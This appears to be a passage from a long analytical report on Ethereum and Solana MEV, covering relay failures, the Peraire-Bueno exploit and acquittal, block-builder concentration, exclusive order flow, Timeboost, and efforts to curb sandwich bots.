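A failure is worse if it happens after the proposer has signed. If the relay doesn't publish the block, the proposer can't safely sign a replacement, because the protocol penalises anyone who signs two blocks for the same slot. The slot stays empty, and the next proposer may well have the same problem.

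Ethereum's client software, which validators run, includes a circuit breaker that counts recent empty slots. When there are too many, the client stops requesting blocks from outside builders and makes its own until the chain recovers. The limits differ between clients, and operators can change them. Each validator's computer switches separately, so no company has to declare an emergency and no official can use the breaker to shut out builders.

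On 12 April 2023, a bug in Prysm, a client that about 40% of the network used, affected validators who bought blocks through MEV-Boost. According to an incident report from Arbitrum (2023), five to six blocks went missing per epoch, a period of 32 slots. About 80% of validators used MEV-Boost, so roughly ten proposers per epoch ran both programs (0.40 × 0.80 × 32 ≈ 10). Only about half of them lost their blocks, because the bug appeared only in blocks that contained a certain kind of message from validators.

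A circuit breaker triggered only by consecutive missed slots would often have failed to detect this problem. With about 17% of slots empty at random, three empty slots in a row would have occurred in only about one epoch in eight. Counting missed slots over a whole epoch would have detected the problem much sooner. Switching to local blocks would have fixed it, because the bug did not affect validators who built their own blocks.

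The circuit breaker halts outside builders but not bots. Local builders normally rank transactions by their tips, so bots would go back to bidding in public, without the protection of bundles. Bots would also see fewer users' trades at first. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives* estimates that about 35% of all transactions, and 80% of those on decentralized exchanges, never appear in the mempool. Those trades would have to either wait for builders to return or enter the mempool, where bots could see them.

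### A proposer robs the bots

A sandwich bot depends on the proposer publishing the block exactly as the builder arranged it. If somebody removes the user's trade and the bot's sale but keeps the bot's purchase, the bot is left with tokens it bought at a bad price.

In early April 2023 two brothers who ran a validator, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, exploited a flaw in a relay to trade against several sandwich bots. They sent eight transactions to the mempool as bait. Bots prepared sandwiches around them, and a builder put the sandwiches into a block that the brothers' validator was due to propose. The validator then signed a header that could not belong to a valid block. Ultra Sound's relay did not check the faulty part and revealed the block's contents. The brothers then published their own block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had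 just bought.

Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), published within days of the incident, put the proceeds at about $20 million, and prosecutors later put them at about $25 million. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) reports that the network penalised the validator about 1 ETH for signing two blocks. Even losing the full 32 ETH deposit would not have deterred the brothers, because the deposit would have matched the $25 million only if one ether were worth about $780,000.

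The relay failed to make a check that builders and searchers depended on, though it had not cheated anyone. Most relays had the same flaw, so a choice of ten relays would give little protection against it. Anyone could start a relay, but many operators ran the same open-source code, which Flashbots maintained.

Developers released five patches in the following days, according to Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023). The repair added a check that made relays slower, according to Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023). Validators vote on each block a few seconds into its slot, so a block that arrives late may miss their votes, and the next proposer may build on the block before it. On 6 April Ethereum briefly discarded more blocks than usual for this reason. Flashbots had also found a related attack based on timing, and wasn't sure whether the defence against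 it was worth the side effects.

Relay operators could change the rules for most of Ethereum's blocks within days. They used this power to protect the bots, whose owners were among their most valuable customers, but the repair did not help users who lost money to sandwich attacks.

### The trial

The brothers were arrested and charged only after the market had adapted. A May 2024 indictment charged them with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. They were the first people to face federal charges for this kind of scheme. After a three-week trial in New York, the jurors deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). DL News reported that prosecutors wanted a second trial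 and that the brothers asked the judge to dismiss the charges.

Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement that matters to the person it deceives, and she found that prosecutors had not proved one. Sending a transaction to the mempool was not a promise to include it in a block. The false header was not material because the relay never checked the faulty fields, so they could not have affected what it did.

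The relay's lax checking made the theft possible. It also helped to clear the people who exploited it, because fraud requires that someone be deceived, and it is hard to deceive a program about something it doesn't check.

Prosecutors had argued that the brothers broke the rules honest validators follow. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, Clarke accepted that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, the trader behind the Aave loss of 2022, whose convictions over a different exploit had been overturned on similar grounds. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency lobbying group, had warned that the prosecution's theory would let the government write a code of conduct for validators.

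The ruling is narrower than "code is law", the slogan in Protos' headline, and legislators could write rules against what the brothers did. Clarke said she was not deciding whether their conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also said that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

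Without them, her reasoning protects sandwich bots about as well as it protects the brothers. A bot that buys ahead of a user makes no false statement and has not agreed to any terms that forbid the trade. A prosecutor who charged a bot's owner with wire fraud over sandwich trades would now have a harder case to make.

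## 2023–2026: a few block builders win the valuable transactions

The builder decides which transactions go into a block and in what order, and a relay only passes the block on. In late 2022 no builder made more than a fifth of Ethereum's blocks, but by September 2024 two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together made 87.7%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Better software gives a builder only a temporary advantage. Much of the code for building blocks is open source, and every finished block is public, so competitors can work out a builder's methods and copy them. But they can't include transactions they never receive. Private order flow consists of transactions that reach builders without passing through the mempool. It is called exclusive order flow when it goes to one builder or only a few. Most of the money in block building now comes from exclusive order flow.

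### Why a bot would choose one builder

The block auction can make it worthwhile for a bot to send its trade to only one builder, even though sending it to every builder gives the trade the best chance of getting into the next block.

Suppose builders A and B each hold ordinary transactions that pay 0.040 ETH in fees. A bot has found an arbitrage worth 0.020 ETH and offers 0.018 ETH of that to get it included. If it sends the trade to both builders, both blocks are worth 0.058 ETH, the builders bid each other up to about that amount, and the proposer gets nearly everything. If it sends the trade only to A, B can't bid more than 0.040 ETH without losing money. A wins with a bid of 0.041 ETH and has 0.017 ETH left, part of which it can pay back to the bot's owner.

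The catch is that the bot earns nothing when A loses the auction. By sending the trade to everyone, it would keep 0.002 ETH almost every time. To do equally well with a single builder, it has to keep 0.002 ETH divided by that builder's chance of winning:

| Builder's chance of winning the block | What the bot must keep per trade | Share of the 0.020 ETH |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 ETH | 20% |
| 20% | 0.010 ETH | 50% |
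| 10% | 0.020 ETH | 100% |

A builder that wins half the blocks can attract the bot with a refund of 0.002 ETH, while one that wins a tenth of them would have to refund the whole value of the trade. The large builder therefore gets the exclusive trade, which helps it win more blocks and attract more bots. Öz and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers.

The table leaves out two things. First, a very valuable trade raises the builder's chance of winning, so an owner with large enough trades can sometimes make even a small builder win. Second, another bot may be after the same price gap, in which case B's block contains a similar trade and A's advantage disappears. *Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second point with Banana Gun, a service that lets people trade tokens by sending messages on Telegram. Banana Gun bundles its customers' orders for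 a newly launched token and sends the bundle only to Titan. Hardly anyone else trades such a token, so no other builder has anything comparable.

A builder can also enter the loop by bidding more than its block is worth. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* found that Beaverbuild lost money as a builder on almost a third of the 1.6 million blocks it won between August 2023 and March 2025. These losses totaled $2.31 million, less than $5 per losing block, which is a cheap way to maintain a high win rate.

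### Measuring exclusivity

Zhang and colleagues compare each builder's share of a flow's fees with its share of all blocks. If Titan builds half of all blocks and half of a bot's fees end up in them, the bot may be sending its trades to every builder. They define a flow as all the transactions that call one contract, because searchers often change the accounts they send from but tend to keep the contract that holds their strategy.

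The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

divergence = sum over builders of p × ln(p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the flow's fees that a builder receives, and s is its share of all blocks. Suppose three builders make 50%, 30% and 20% of blocks, and a flow pays them 90%, 5% and 5% of its fees. Its divergence is

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.529 − 0.090 − 0.069 = 0.37 nats.

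(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) A flow that paid 50%, 30% and 20% would score zero. One that paid everything to the largest builder would score 0.69, and one that paid everything to the smallest would score 1.61, because that is much less likely to happen by chance.

Zhang and colleagues calculate this for each week, multiply it by the square root of the fees paid that week in ether, and add up the weeks. They call a flow exclusive if its total exceeds 108.03, a cutoff they chose by testing the measure on 175 contracts whose behavior was already known. If the flow in the example paid 100 ETH a week, it would score 3.7 a week and pass the cutoff in its thirtieth week. At 1 ETH a week, it would take more than five years to pass, longer than the two years the study covers.

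So the measure finds flows that are both lopsided and large. It can also flag a large flow that isn't exclusive, because the divergence is never negative, so small accidental differences add up over two years. For example, Uniswap's main public gateway scored 108.07, and the researchers removed it by hand.

That left 75 exclusive flows out of 164,249. They paid builders 280,555 ETH between September 2023 and August 2025, about 71% of builders' revenue from trading. Earlier research had missed 68 of the 75.

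Exclusive flow didn't always make a builder grow. One arbitrage contract paid 5,715 ETH in fees over the two years and sent 97.4% of its business to a builder called "I can haz block?", which stayed small. Titan and Beaverbuild's market shares rose along with their exclusive flow until about October 2024, after which the link weakened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that by then the two were big enough to attract searchers without exclusive flow.

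### Exclusive transactions without exclusive partners

Finished blocks don't show whether losing builders had the same transactions. Pahari and Canidio (2025), in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, therefore examined all 15,097 blocks, winning and losing, that builders submitted to one relay during eight minutes on 3 December 2024. In the winning blocks, 84% of the fees came from transactions that only one builder had. Excluding near-copies that the same sender had given to different builders, the figure was 77%.

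Only about 7% of the value of these exclusive transactions came from senders who dealt with a single builder, while about 69% came from senders who dealt with two. For example, a searcher might send one version of a trade to Titan and another, with a different fee, to rsync.

The two studies count different things, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 71%. The flow that pays three builders 90%, 5% and 5% is exclusive by Zhang and colleagues' measure, while Pahari and Canidio would record a sender with three builders. The eight-minute sample is also very short, and Beaverbuild sent few of its blocks to that relay. Still, many of the most valuable bots were apparently already connected to a second builder, which matters a great deal if the first one ever refuses them.

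Exclusivity also affected some ordinary users. In 12 cases, a user's transaction went to one builder, waited there for two or three blocks, and then appeared in the public mempool. A bot appears to have sandwiched one of these transactions.

### The searchers that own builders

CEX-DEX arbitrage suits exclusive deals well because it produces valuable trades in almost every volatile period. The 2025 study of these trades identified 7.2 million of them, made by 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. Half of each trade takes place on a centralized exchange, hidden from view, so the study estimated its timing. For each searcher, it used the moment when closing the trades would typically have been most profitable, such as 0.5 seconds after the block was due for the firm SCP and 1.5 seconds after for the trading firm Wintermute.

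By this estimate, the 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million, about $1 for every $1,000 they traded. The figure is an upper estimate for the trades identified, because it ignores the effect of the searchers' own sales on exchange prices. Wintermute, SCP and an unidentified searcher that the researchers call Kayle took 73% of the total, and their share reached about 90% by early 2025.

Wintermute ran the builder rsync, and SCP was part of the same business as Beaverbuild. The table compares them with Kayle and with Shen, another unidentified searcher, which spread its trades among builders:

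| Searcher | Main builder | Estimated revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | rsync (its own) | $71.4m | $47.1m | $24.3m | 21% |
| SCP | Beaverbuild (its own) | $71.1m | $57.4m | $13.7m | 19% |
| Kayle | Titan | $28.3m | $16.0m | $12.3m | 28% |
| Shen | None | $18.1m | $6.3m | $11.8m | 53% |

Shen kept nearly as much as Kayle on less than a third of the volume. Working independently was therefore more profitable per trade, but independent searchers were losing ground. By early 2025, only 11 of the 23 searchers in the study's wider sample were still active.

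SCP's low margin is misleading because most of what it paid went to its own builder, Beaverbuild. Beaverbuild kept $66.7 million, about six times what SCP earned from its trades in Beaverbuild's blocks. Titan had no searcher of its own and kept more, $92.4 million, though it probably paid some of that back to searchers in private refunds.

The study also looked for direct evidence of the feedback loop. Kayle was a minor searcher until June 2024, when it began to grow quickly together with Titan. Over the next four months, the share of all CEX-DEX volume that came from Kayle and landed in Titan's blocks moved closely with Titan's share of blocks. The correlation was 0.74 on the same day and 0.66 when Titan's share was measured a day later. It was about as strong when the volume share was measured a day later instead.

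These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If Kayle had sent every trade to every builder, more of its volume would still have landed in Titan's blocks on days when Titan won more blocks. Both numbers also change slowly, so yesterday's value of one will predict today's value of the other. The payments are stronger evidence. Kayle split its volume almost evenly between Titan and Beaverbuild, yet it sent its more profitable trades to Titan and paid Titan about twice as much as all other builders combined.

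Titan's growth reduced the market share of Wintermute's builder, rsync, which had fallen below 5% of blocks by September 2024. Wintermute then seems to have stopped subsidizing rsync, and its profit margin as a searcher recovered.

### Beaverbuild gives up its own builder

In late 2024 Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind launched BuilderNet to break the loop. Blockworks' *Flashbots’ BuilderNet to address Ethereum block builder centralization* describes how several operators run the same builder together and share the transactions that any of them receives. The builder runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. BuilderNet pays refunds to searchers and apps according to how much value their transactions added, which was supposed to let an independent searcher do as well as one that owned a builder.

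The best account of what happened next is Rosenmayr and Samadi's *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (2026). They wrote it for Greenfield, an investment firm that owns a stake in Titan's parent company, Gattaca. They disclose the stake and thank Titan's team for reviewing the article. Their figures come from public blockchain data that anyone can query, but their explanations deserve more caution.

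In mid-2025 Beaverbuild announced that it would retire its own builder and bring its business partners to BuilderNet. It and Titan each had about 40% of blocks at the time. The partners mostly didn't follow:

- Maestro, another Telegram trading service, at first moved to BuilderNet with Beaverbuild but had come to prefer Titan by about February 2026.
- The sandwich bot known as jaredfromsubway had sent its trades only to Beaverbuild, and began sending them to all the larger builders.
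- SCP stayed loyal and sent its trades only to BuilderNet.

SCP lost most of its market share because it stayed loyal to its builder. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) reports that SCP and Wintermute together accounted for more than 75% of the fees paid by CEX-DEX bots in April 2025. SCP's share began falling in December 2025 and was about 5% in the first three months of 2026, compared with 70% for Wintermute. Wintermute had been working almost exclusively with Titan since about November 2025.

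Rosenmayr and Samadi blame BuilderNet's loss of business on its technology. Its operators have to run Flashbots' standard code without their own improvements, and the sealed hardware may slow them down. This explanation is plausible, but investors in Titan would also want it to be true. Rosenmayr and Samadi overstate the loss in places. They write in their summary that jaredfromsubway came to prefer Titan, but in their data it uses all the larger builders about equally. They also count Wintermute among the business BuilderNet failed to keep, although Wintermute had previously used rsync.

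*Boost+* gives a reason unrelated to speed for searchers to leave BuilderNet. BuilderNet's rules apply only inside it, so they can't stop a searcher from making a private deal with an outside builder when that deal pays better.

### Half the blocks and most of the surplus

Rated's *PBS Landscape*, a page that tracks Ethereum's builders, showed these figures for about a day's worth of blocks in June 2026:

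| Builder | Share of blocks | Median block value |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | 50.6% | 0.0104 ETH |
| BuilderNet | 29.9% | 0.0084 ETH |
| Quasar | 15.5% | 0.0068 ETH |
| Eureka | 1.2% | 0.0068 ETH |
| bobTheBuilder | 0.9% | 0.0238 ETH |
| All others | 1.8% | varies |

The top three builders made 96% of the blocks that day. One day is a small sample, but Titan's share matches the "roughly half" that Rosenmayr and Samadi reported, and Pahari and Canidio gave the same figure in November 2025.

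Rosenmayr and Samadi also claim that Titan gets 80–85% of all builder surplus. A builder's surplus is what it has left at the end of a block. If the block brings in 1 ETH and the builder pays the proposer 0.9 ETH, the surplus is 0.1 ETH. By this measure, builders have kept $404 million since the start of 2024, while validators received $1.36 billion. Titan kept $211 million, including $34 million from a single fee in March 2026.

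Builders later refund some of their surplus to the searchers and apps that sent them the transactions, so their profit is smaller than their surplus. These refunds are hard to trace. A builder with many exclusive partners probably owes more in refunds than its competitors, so Titan's share of profits may well be lower than 80%.

No independent source confirms the 80–85% figure, but the CEX-DEX study, which covers an earlier period, also found that Titan kept more than Beaverbuild. One of its authors works at Flashbots, which competes with Titan through BuilderNet, so that author has no obvious reason to favor Titan.

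Titan's partners are the likely reason for the surplus. Seven addresses paid most of the priority fees in the 30 days that Rosenmayr and Samadi examined. Four of them seemed to send their transactions only to Titan: Wintermute, Maestro, Banana Gun and an unidentified CEX-DEX bot whose address begins with 0xbdb. The bot had appeared only months earlier and was already paying about as much in fees as Wintermute.

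### Does the design lead to concentration?

Zhang and colleagues call concentration an inevitable result of letting builders compete for whole blocks. A bid that is 0.001 ETH too low earns nothing, so a small advantage wins the entire block. A large builder also sees more transactions than its rivals and can spread the cost of its computers over more blocks. A newcomer needs exclusive transaction flow to win blocks, but can't get it without already winning them. These advantages mattered little when validators assembled their own blocks, because the protocol chose a validator at random each time.

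Rosenmayr and Samadi answer that this market is the opposite of a platform monopoly because no builder can lock its partners in. Searchers and trading services stay with a builder only while it serves them well, and several of the largest switched to another builder within a year.

Relationships can be contestable while the market stays concentrated, with a different company at the top from time to time. Beaverbuild went from 40% of blocks to less than 1% in about a year, so a dominant builder's position is not safe. But the valuable flow that left it didn't spread out among many builders, and a good part went to the one remaining large rival.

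"Inevitable" is too strong for the evidence. Zhang and colleagues studied one market over three years, and their data end in August 2025. Quasar was a newcomer in 2025 and had 15.5% of blocks by June 2026, despite entry barriers that they describe as insurmountable. It gained that share by first subsidising its blocks and then specialising in blocks that earn it almost nothing, and it seems to have no exclusive partners. So a newcomer could still win blocks in 2026, but it was much harder to make money from them.

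The part of the argument about switching matters more for searcher bots, because a builder that produces half of all blocks threatens a bot only if the bot cannot switch to another builder.

### What Titan could refuse

If Titan had stopped accepting transactions from one bot in June 2026, the bot could still have sent them to BuilderNet, Quasar and a dozen smaller builders, which together made 49% of blocks. The bot would have missed about half of its opportunities, and probably more than half of the best ones, because Titan wins more than its share of the valuable blocks.

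The refusal would also cost Titan money. In Rosenmayr and Samadi's data, fees from jaredfromsubway made up about 14% of the value of Titan's blocks and more than 21% of the value of its main competitors' blocks. If Titan's block is worth 0.050 ETH with the bot's fees and its best rival's is worth 0.045 ETH, Titan wins. Without those fees, Titan's block is worth 0.043 ETH and loses to the rival's block, which includes the sandwich anyway.

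If Titan refused every bot, the effect would be much stronger. MEV strategies account for 66–80% of all priority fees, so Titan would be bidding in auctions with a third or less of its usual revenue. It would soon stop being a large builder, and the bots would move to whoever replaced it.

The decline of SCP, one of the two biggest CEX-DEX bots, is the closest thing to a real test of whether a builder can stop this trading. SCP chose to stay with BuilderNet, and Titan didn't refuse it; other things may also have contributed to its decline. But within months of losing the strong builder it had relied on, SCP had almost vanished from the market, and its rivals had taken over its trades. A builder can ruin a single bot this way, but the price gaps will still close as usual.

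Titan's main power may be choosing which bot wins. Wintermute and the 0xbdb bot paid 83% of the fees in CEX-DEX arbitrage in mid-2026, and both relied on Titan. When they chase the same price gap, Titan's software puts one of them first. Titan presumably favours the higher bid, since that is how it earns money, but outsiders can't check. A builder that quietly favoured one of the two could determine which dominates CEX-DEX arbitrage without refusing either's transactions.

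A sudden outage of Titan's servers would hurt its exclusive partners most. Other builders' bids would win the auctions and ordinary users would hardly notice, but bots that send their trades only to Titan would miss every block until their owners redirected them. Connecting to another builder takes little work, and many searchers had already done it, but the exclusive partners would lose the custom services and refunds they had negotiated with Titan.

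A joint refusal by Titan, BuilderNet and Quasar would come much closer to a ban. They build all but 4% of blocks, so a refused transaction would wait 25 blocks on average, or about five minutes, and very few arbitrage opportunities last that long. But this would take an agreement among three competitors, and each could profit by breaking it. BuilderNet itself has several operators.

The owner of a refused bot could also run a builder. The owner of one large sandwich bot, with an address beginning 0x01FD, seems to have done this. The bot sends its trades only to bobTheBuilder, apparently run by the same team, and passes on all its profits so that the builder can bid more. BobTheBuilder won fewer than 1% of blocks in June, but its median block was worth more than twice as much as Titan's. A bot that builds its own blocks will lose most auctions but can win when its trade is valuable enough.

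Titan is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that no single party can stop the bots while the chain keeps running, although it can seriously damage any one of them.

### Moving the auction into the protocol

Ethereum's developers are working on two changes to block building. The first, EIP-7732, is part of the Glamsterdam upgrade and replaces the part of the relay's job that requires the most trust. (An EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, is a numbered proposal to change the rules.) Today a relay holds the builder's block until the proposer has signed for it. Under the new rules, as Frances (2026) explains in *Ethereum News*, a sale works like this:

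1. The builder commits to a particular set of transactions and a payment.
2. The proposer puts that commitment into its own block, without the transactions.
3. The builder reveals the transactions.
4. A committee of validators votes on whether the builder revealed them on time.
5. The protocol itself pays the proposer.

This should make it harder for a faulty or dishonest relay to disrupt the market, although relays may survive in some form. It does not stop exclusive flow and a high win rate from reinforcing each other. The highest bid would normally still win, and Titan could still bid highest for the same reasons as before.

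The schedule has slipped. Ethereum.org's *Glamsterdam* page at one point gave an expected date of the last quarter of 2026 for the upgrade on the main network, after a launch on the Hoodi test network on 27 October. The upgrade went live on another test network, Sepolia, in October, but the developers later moved the Hoodi launch to 15 December, according to The Block. The main network will therefore almost certainly not use EIP-7732 before 2027.

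The second change, EIP-7805, would limit builders' power to exclude transactions. For each block, the protocol would randomly choose 16 validators, and each would publish an inclusion list of valid transactions it had seen in the mempool. The builder would have to include the listed transactions if there was room. Other validators would refuse to vote for a block that omitted listed transactions without good reason, so that block would normally not become part of the chain. Even if every large builder refused to include someone's payment, one honest validator among the 16 could get it included.

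Inclusion lists would help a refused bot much less, because they don't fix a transaction's position in the block. The builder could put the bot's arbitrage last, after a rival had closed the price gap, and the bot would pay the fee for a failed transaction. Position matters a lot to bots. In May 2026, the first 5% of transactions in a block paid between 35% and 65% of its priority fees, depending on the builder. A refused bot would also have to show its trade in the mempool, where other bots could copy it.

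Inclusion lists would protect ordinary users from builders far better than they would protect bots, because a builder could obey every list and still filter out arbitrage by placing the bots' transactions at positions in the block where they are worthless.

The Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 9* (2026) announced in April that developers had chosen EIP-7805 as a main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam. In November, Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, co-founder of the research group Ethlabs, was the most outspoken of those who wanted to drop EIP-7805. He argued that developers should concentrate on protecting Ethereum against quantum computers. Ethlabs had proposed bringing that work forward from 2029 to 2027, partly because it expects AI to speed up attacks on cryptography. The developers were divided and postponed the decision to a meeting planned for about 10 December.

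## 2022–2026: chains whose operators can stop the bots

On many newer chains, a single company already has more power over transactions than all of Ethereum's builders together. Base and Arbitrum, two of the largest, are layer-2 chains, which process transactions themselves and publish a compressed record on Ethereum. The exchange company Coinbase runs Base's only sequencer, and Arbitrum's developers run Arbitrum's only sequencer.

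A wallet sends its transaction directly to the sequencer, which puts it in a queue that outsiders can't read. The sequencer chooses the order, executes the transactions and publishes the result, usually within a second or two. If it refuses a transaction, no other operator can include it in the next block. The user can still submit it through a contract on Ethereum, and the sequencer can't block it indefinitely, but inclusion can take up to 12 hours on Base and 24 on Arbitrum. That delay is acceptable for withdrawing savings but too long for a bot trying to profit from a price gap.

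The operator can also readily recognise bots, because it can run every transaction before deciding what to do with it. It could drop any transaction that buys and resells a token, or it could place its own arbitrage behind each user's trade and leave nothing for other bots. CEX-DEX trades would be harder to catch, as on Ethereum. But for atomic arbitrage on these chains, the claim that no single party can stop the bots while the chain keeps running is false, though neither operator is known to have tried.

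### Hidden queues and blind attempts

Hiding the queue protects users from sandwiches. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of trades up to June 2026 for bots that regularly carried out sandwiches. They found no such bots on Arbitrum, and the 1,889 sandwiches they found on Base made only $3,031 in total before fees. One Base bot was active in August 2023, while a software fault was leaking pending transactions. Another needed no leak because its victims were three wallets that traded predictably. Each kept selling a similar amount of ether, and together they made a sale about every two minutes.

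Keeping pending transactions secret seems to matter more here than the rule for ordering them. Tron, another large chain, orders transactions by arrival as Arbitrum does, but its mempool is public, and the same study found 38,567 sandwiches there.

The hidden queue also conceals arbitrage opportunities. A bot can read prices as of the last finished block, but by the time it reacts, a competitor has usually closed any price gap. So the bot uses probabilistic search, sending a stream of blind transactions that check for a gap as they run.

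Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in 2025, examined a bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for every success. Such a bot makes money only if

average profit per success > 350 × fee for a failed attempt.

A bot that succeeds once in 350 attempts would need to earn $1,750 per success to cover the $5 fee from the earlier Ethereum example, but only 35 cents if the fee were a tenth of a cent. Bots also had no direct way to bid for the place right behind a particular user's trade, so the best way to improve their chances was to send more attempts.

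This wastes a lot of computation. The bot used about 132 million gas per success, although a simple arbitrage between two pools needs about 200,000. Across a million blocks on Base in February 2025, Flashbots attributed 56% of the gas but only 14% of the fees to spam, so other users paid nearly eight times as much per unit of gas. In November 2024, Base processed 15 million gas per second, of which 12 million was not spam. Over the next four months, as Base raised its capacity, the total grew by 11 million, almost all of it spam.

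Flashbots develops auctions meant to replace this kind of bidding, so it had a reason to stress the problem. However, *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* gives similar figures for early 2025, with arbitrage bots using 51% of gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, a chain built with the same software, though only 7% on Arbitrum. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts spam at about a quarter of gas on both Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. The studies define spam differently, and the amount of trading changed during the year, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is real.

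Two searchers were behind more than 80% of the spam on Base. They kept changing contracts, but Flashbots identified them by following their profits to the same addresses. Coinbase could have done the same and refused their transactions. This would probably have worked until the searchers changed how they collected profits or others took their place. Flashbots' signs of spam were repeated price checks with no transfer of tokens, but a bot could easily fool a filter that looked for these by transferring a token. A higher minimum fee is much harder to evade. If a failed attempt cost one cent, the bot would need to earn $3.50 per success, but every ordinary user would also pay more.

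### Timeboost

Arbitrum's queue rewarded bots for reaching the sequencer first, so their owners spent money on faster connections. Since 17 April 2025, Arbitrum has also sold a head start through an auction called Timeboost. Bidders submit sealed bids for each minute. The highest bidder gets sole use of an express lane for that minute and pays the amount of the second-highest bid.

The sequencer delays all other transactions by 200 milliseconds. If an ordinary trade arrives and the winner's trade arrives 150 milliseconds later, the winner's goes first. The winner can't see the ordinary trade while that trade is waiting, so the lane doesn't help much with sandwich attacks. It is mostly useful for CEX-DEX arbitrage, where the bot reacts to a price outside the chain.

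*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) analysed 494,608 of these auctions up to April 2026. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, and a reselling service called Kairos won 99.74% of them. The auctions brought in 2,443 ETH (about $7.1 million, or roughly $14 a minute) for the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the chain.

Bidders have to estimate what a minute will be worth before it starts. *TimeBoost* (2025) found that their bids predicted average profits over longer periods fairly well, but predicted the next minute's profits poorly. Winners sent express transactions in only about 11% of the blocks they controlled, so much of what they bought went unused.

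Kairos, which is owned by Titan's parent company Gattaca, lets bots pay per transaction instead. In February 2026 it added a service for CEX-DEX arbitrage, which Wintermute and Selini began using. From then on Kairos won about 91% of the auctions, and the average price fell from $10–$30 to under $6. The winner pays only the second-highest bid, and the firms that usually placed that bid were now Kairos customers.

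About 30% of express-lane transactions failed, some because of the way Kairos tested transactions. In one block it submitted six that each worked when Messias and Torres replayed them separately, but after the first two had run, the other four failed. Messias and Torres conclude that Timeboost does not reduce spam. That is a little harsh, because the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% afterward, though many other things could have caused such a small drop.

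Timeboost is the clearest demonstration of a sequencer's power to reorder transactions, because one change to the sequencer's software delayed everyone's transactions except a single customer's by a fifth of a second. It also gave the people who govern Arbitrum a financial reason to keep the bots.

### Solana without a mempool

Solana has many validators and no sequencer, but it also has no public mempool. Its validators take turns as leader, each for four blocks in a row, and the schedule is known in advance. Wallets send their transactions straight to the current and upcoming leaders. A bot can therefore sandwich a trade only if somebody who handles the trade gives it an early look.

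Until March 2024, Jito openly let searchers see pending Solana transactions. Validators running the company's software could route incoming transactions through a relayer, which held each one for up to 200 milliseconds while searchers read it. Jito then closed this mempool, citing "negative externalities impacting users on Solana". Heimbach and colleagues counted about 125,000 sandwich attacks a day just before the closure. Over the next three months, the average was about 28,000 a day.

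Jito alone decided to close its feed, and the closure removed more sandwiches than any other measure in the study. But the bots found other sources, and sandwiches increased again in the second half of 2024. Jito could not prevent validators or others from running private feeds.

The next measures targeted validators. Nobody can easily expel a Solana validator, but large holders can withdraw the stake they have delegated to it, which reduces its income and how often it is leader. The Solana Foundation did this in June 2024 to validators it believed were helping sandwich bots. The stake pools Marinade and JitoSOL, which distribute their customers' deposits among validators, took similar steps in February and October 2025.

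| Period | Sandwiches per day | Share spread over several blocks | Share in blocks of over-represented validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jito's mempool open, from July 2023 | 9,000 | 39% | 50% |
| After Jito closed it, March 2024 | 28,000 | 13% | 7% |
| After the Foundation's penalties, June 2024 | 46,000 | 15% | 16% |
| After Marinade's, February 2025 | 26,000 | 79% | 9% |
| After JitoSOL's, October 2025 | 20,000 | 96% | 2% |

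The first average is low because there were hardly any sandwiches in the early months. The last column counts validators whose blocks contained at least one and a half times their fair share of sandwiches. By the end of 2025 such validators had almost disappeared from the data, but there were still 20,000 sandwiches a day. Bots had switched to buying in one block and selling in a later one, often under a different leader. This is riskier because other people may trade in between. Over the three years, bots on Solana still made about $345 million after fees.

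Heimbach and colleagues found that the victims were increasingly concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Axiom's customers made up more than 37% of victims from the second quarter of 2025 onward, at least 13 times their share of trading. Counting only sandwiches with a single victim cuts that ratio by about half. Nearly all their sandwiched transactions carried a mark that makes Jito reject any bundle that places another trade ahead of them. The mark works only inside Jito's bundles, and most of the sandwiches apparently used another route. The study doesn't establish that the apps leaked anything, and their customers are attractive victims anyway because they trade obscure tokens in small pools.

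In September 2026 Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs accused validators of selling information about trades before they were executed. According to Protos' *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*, he alleged that the validator company Everstake sold a feed of pending transactions through a service called Blockspace, and that its salespeople offered other validators 10 SOL (about $1,000) or more a month to contribute. He traced payments to four other firms: Prostaking, RockawayX, Staking Facilities and Stake.org.

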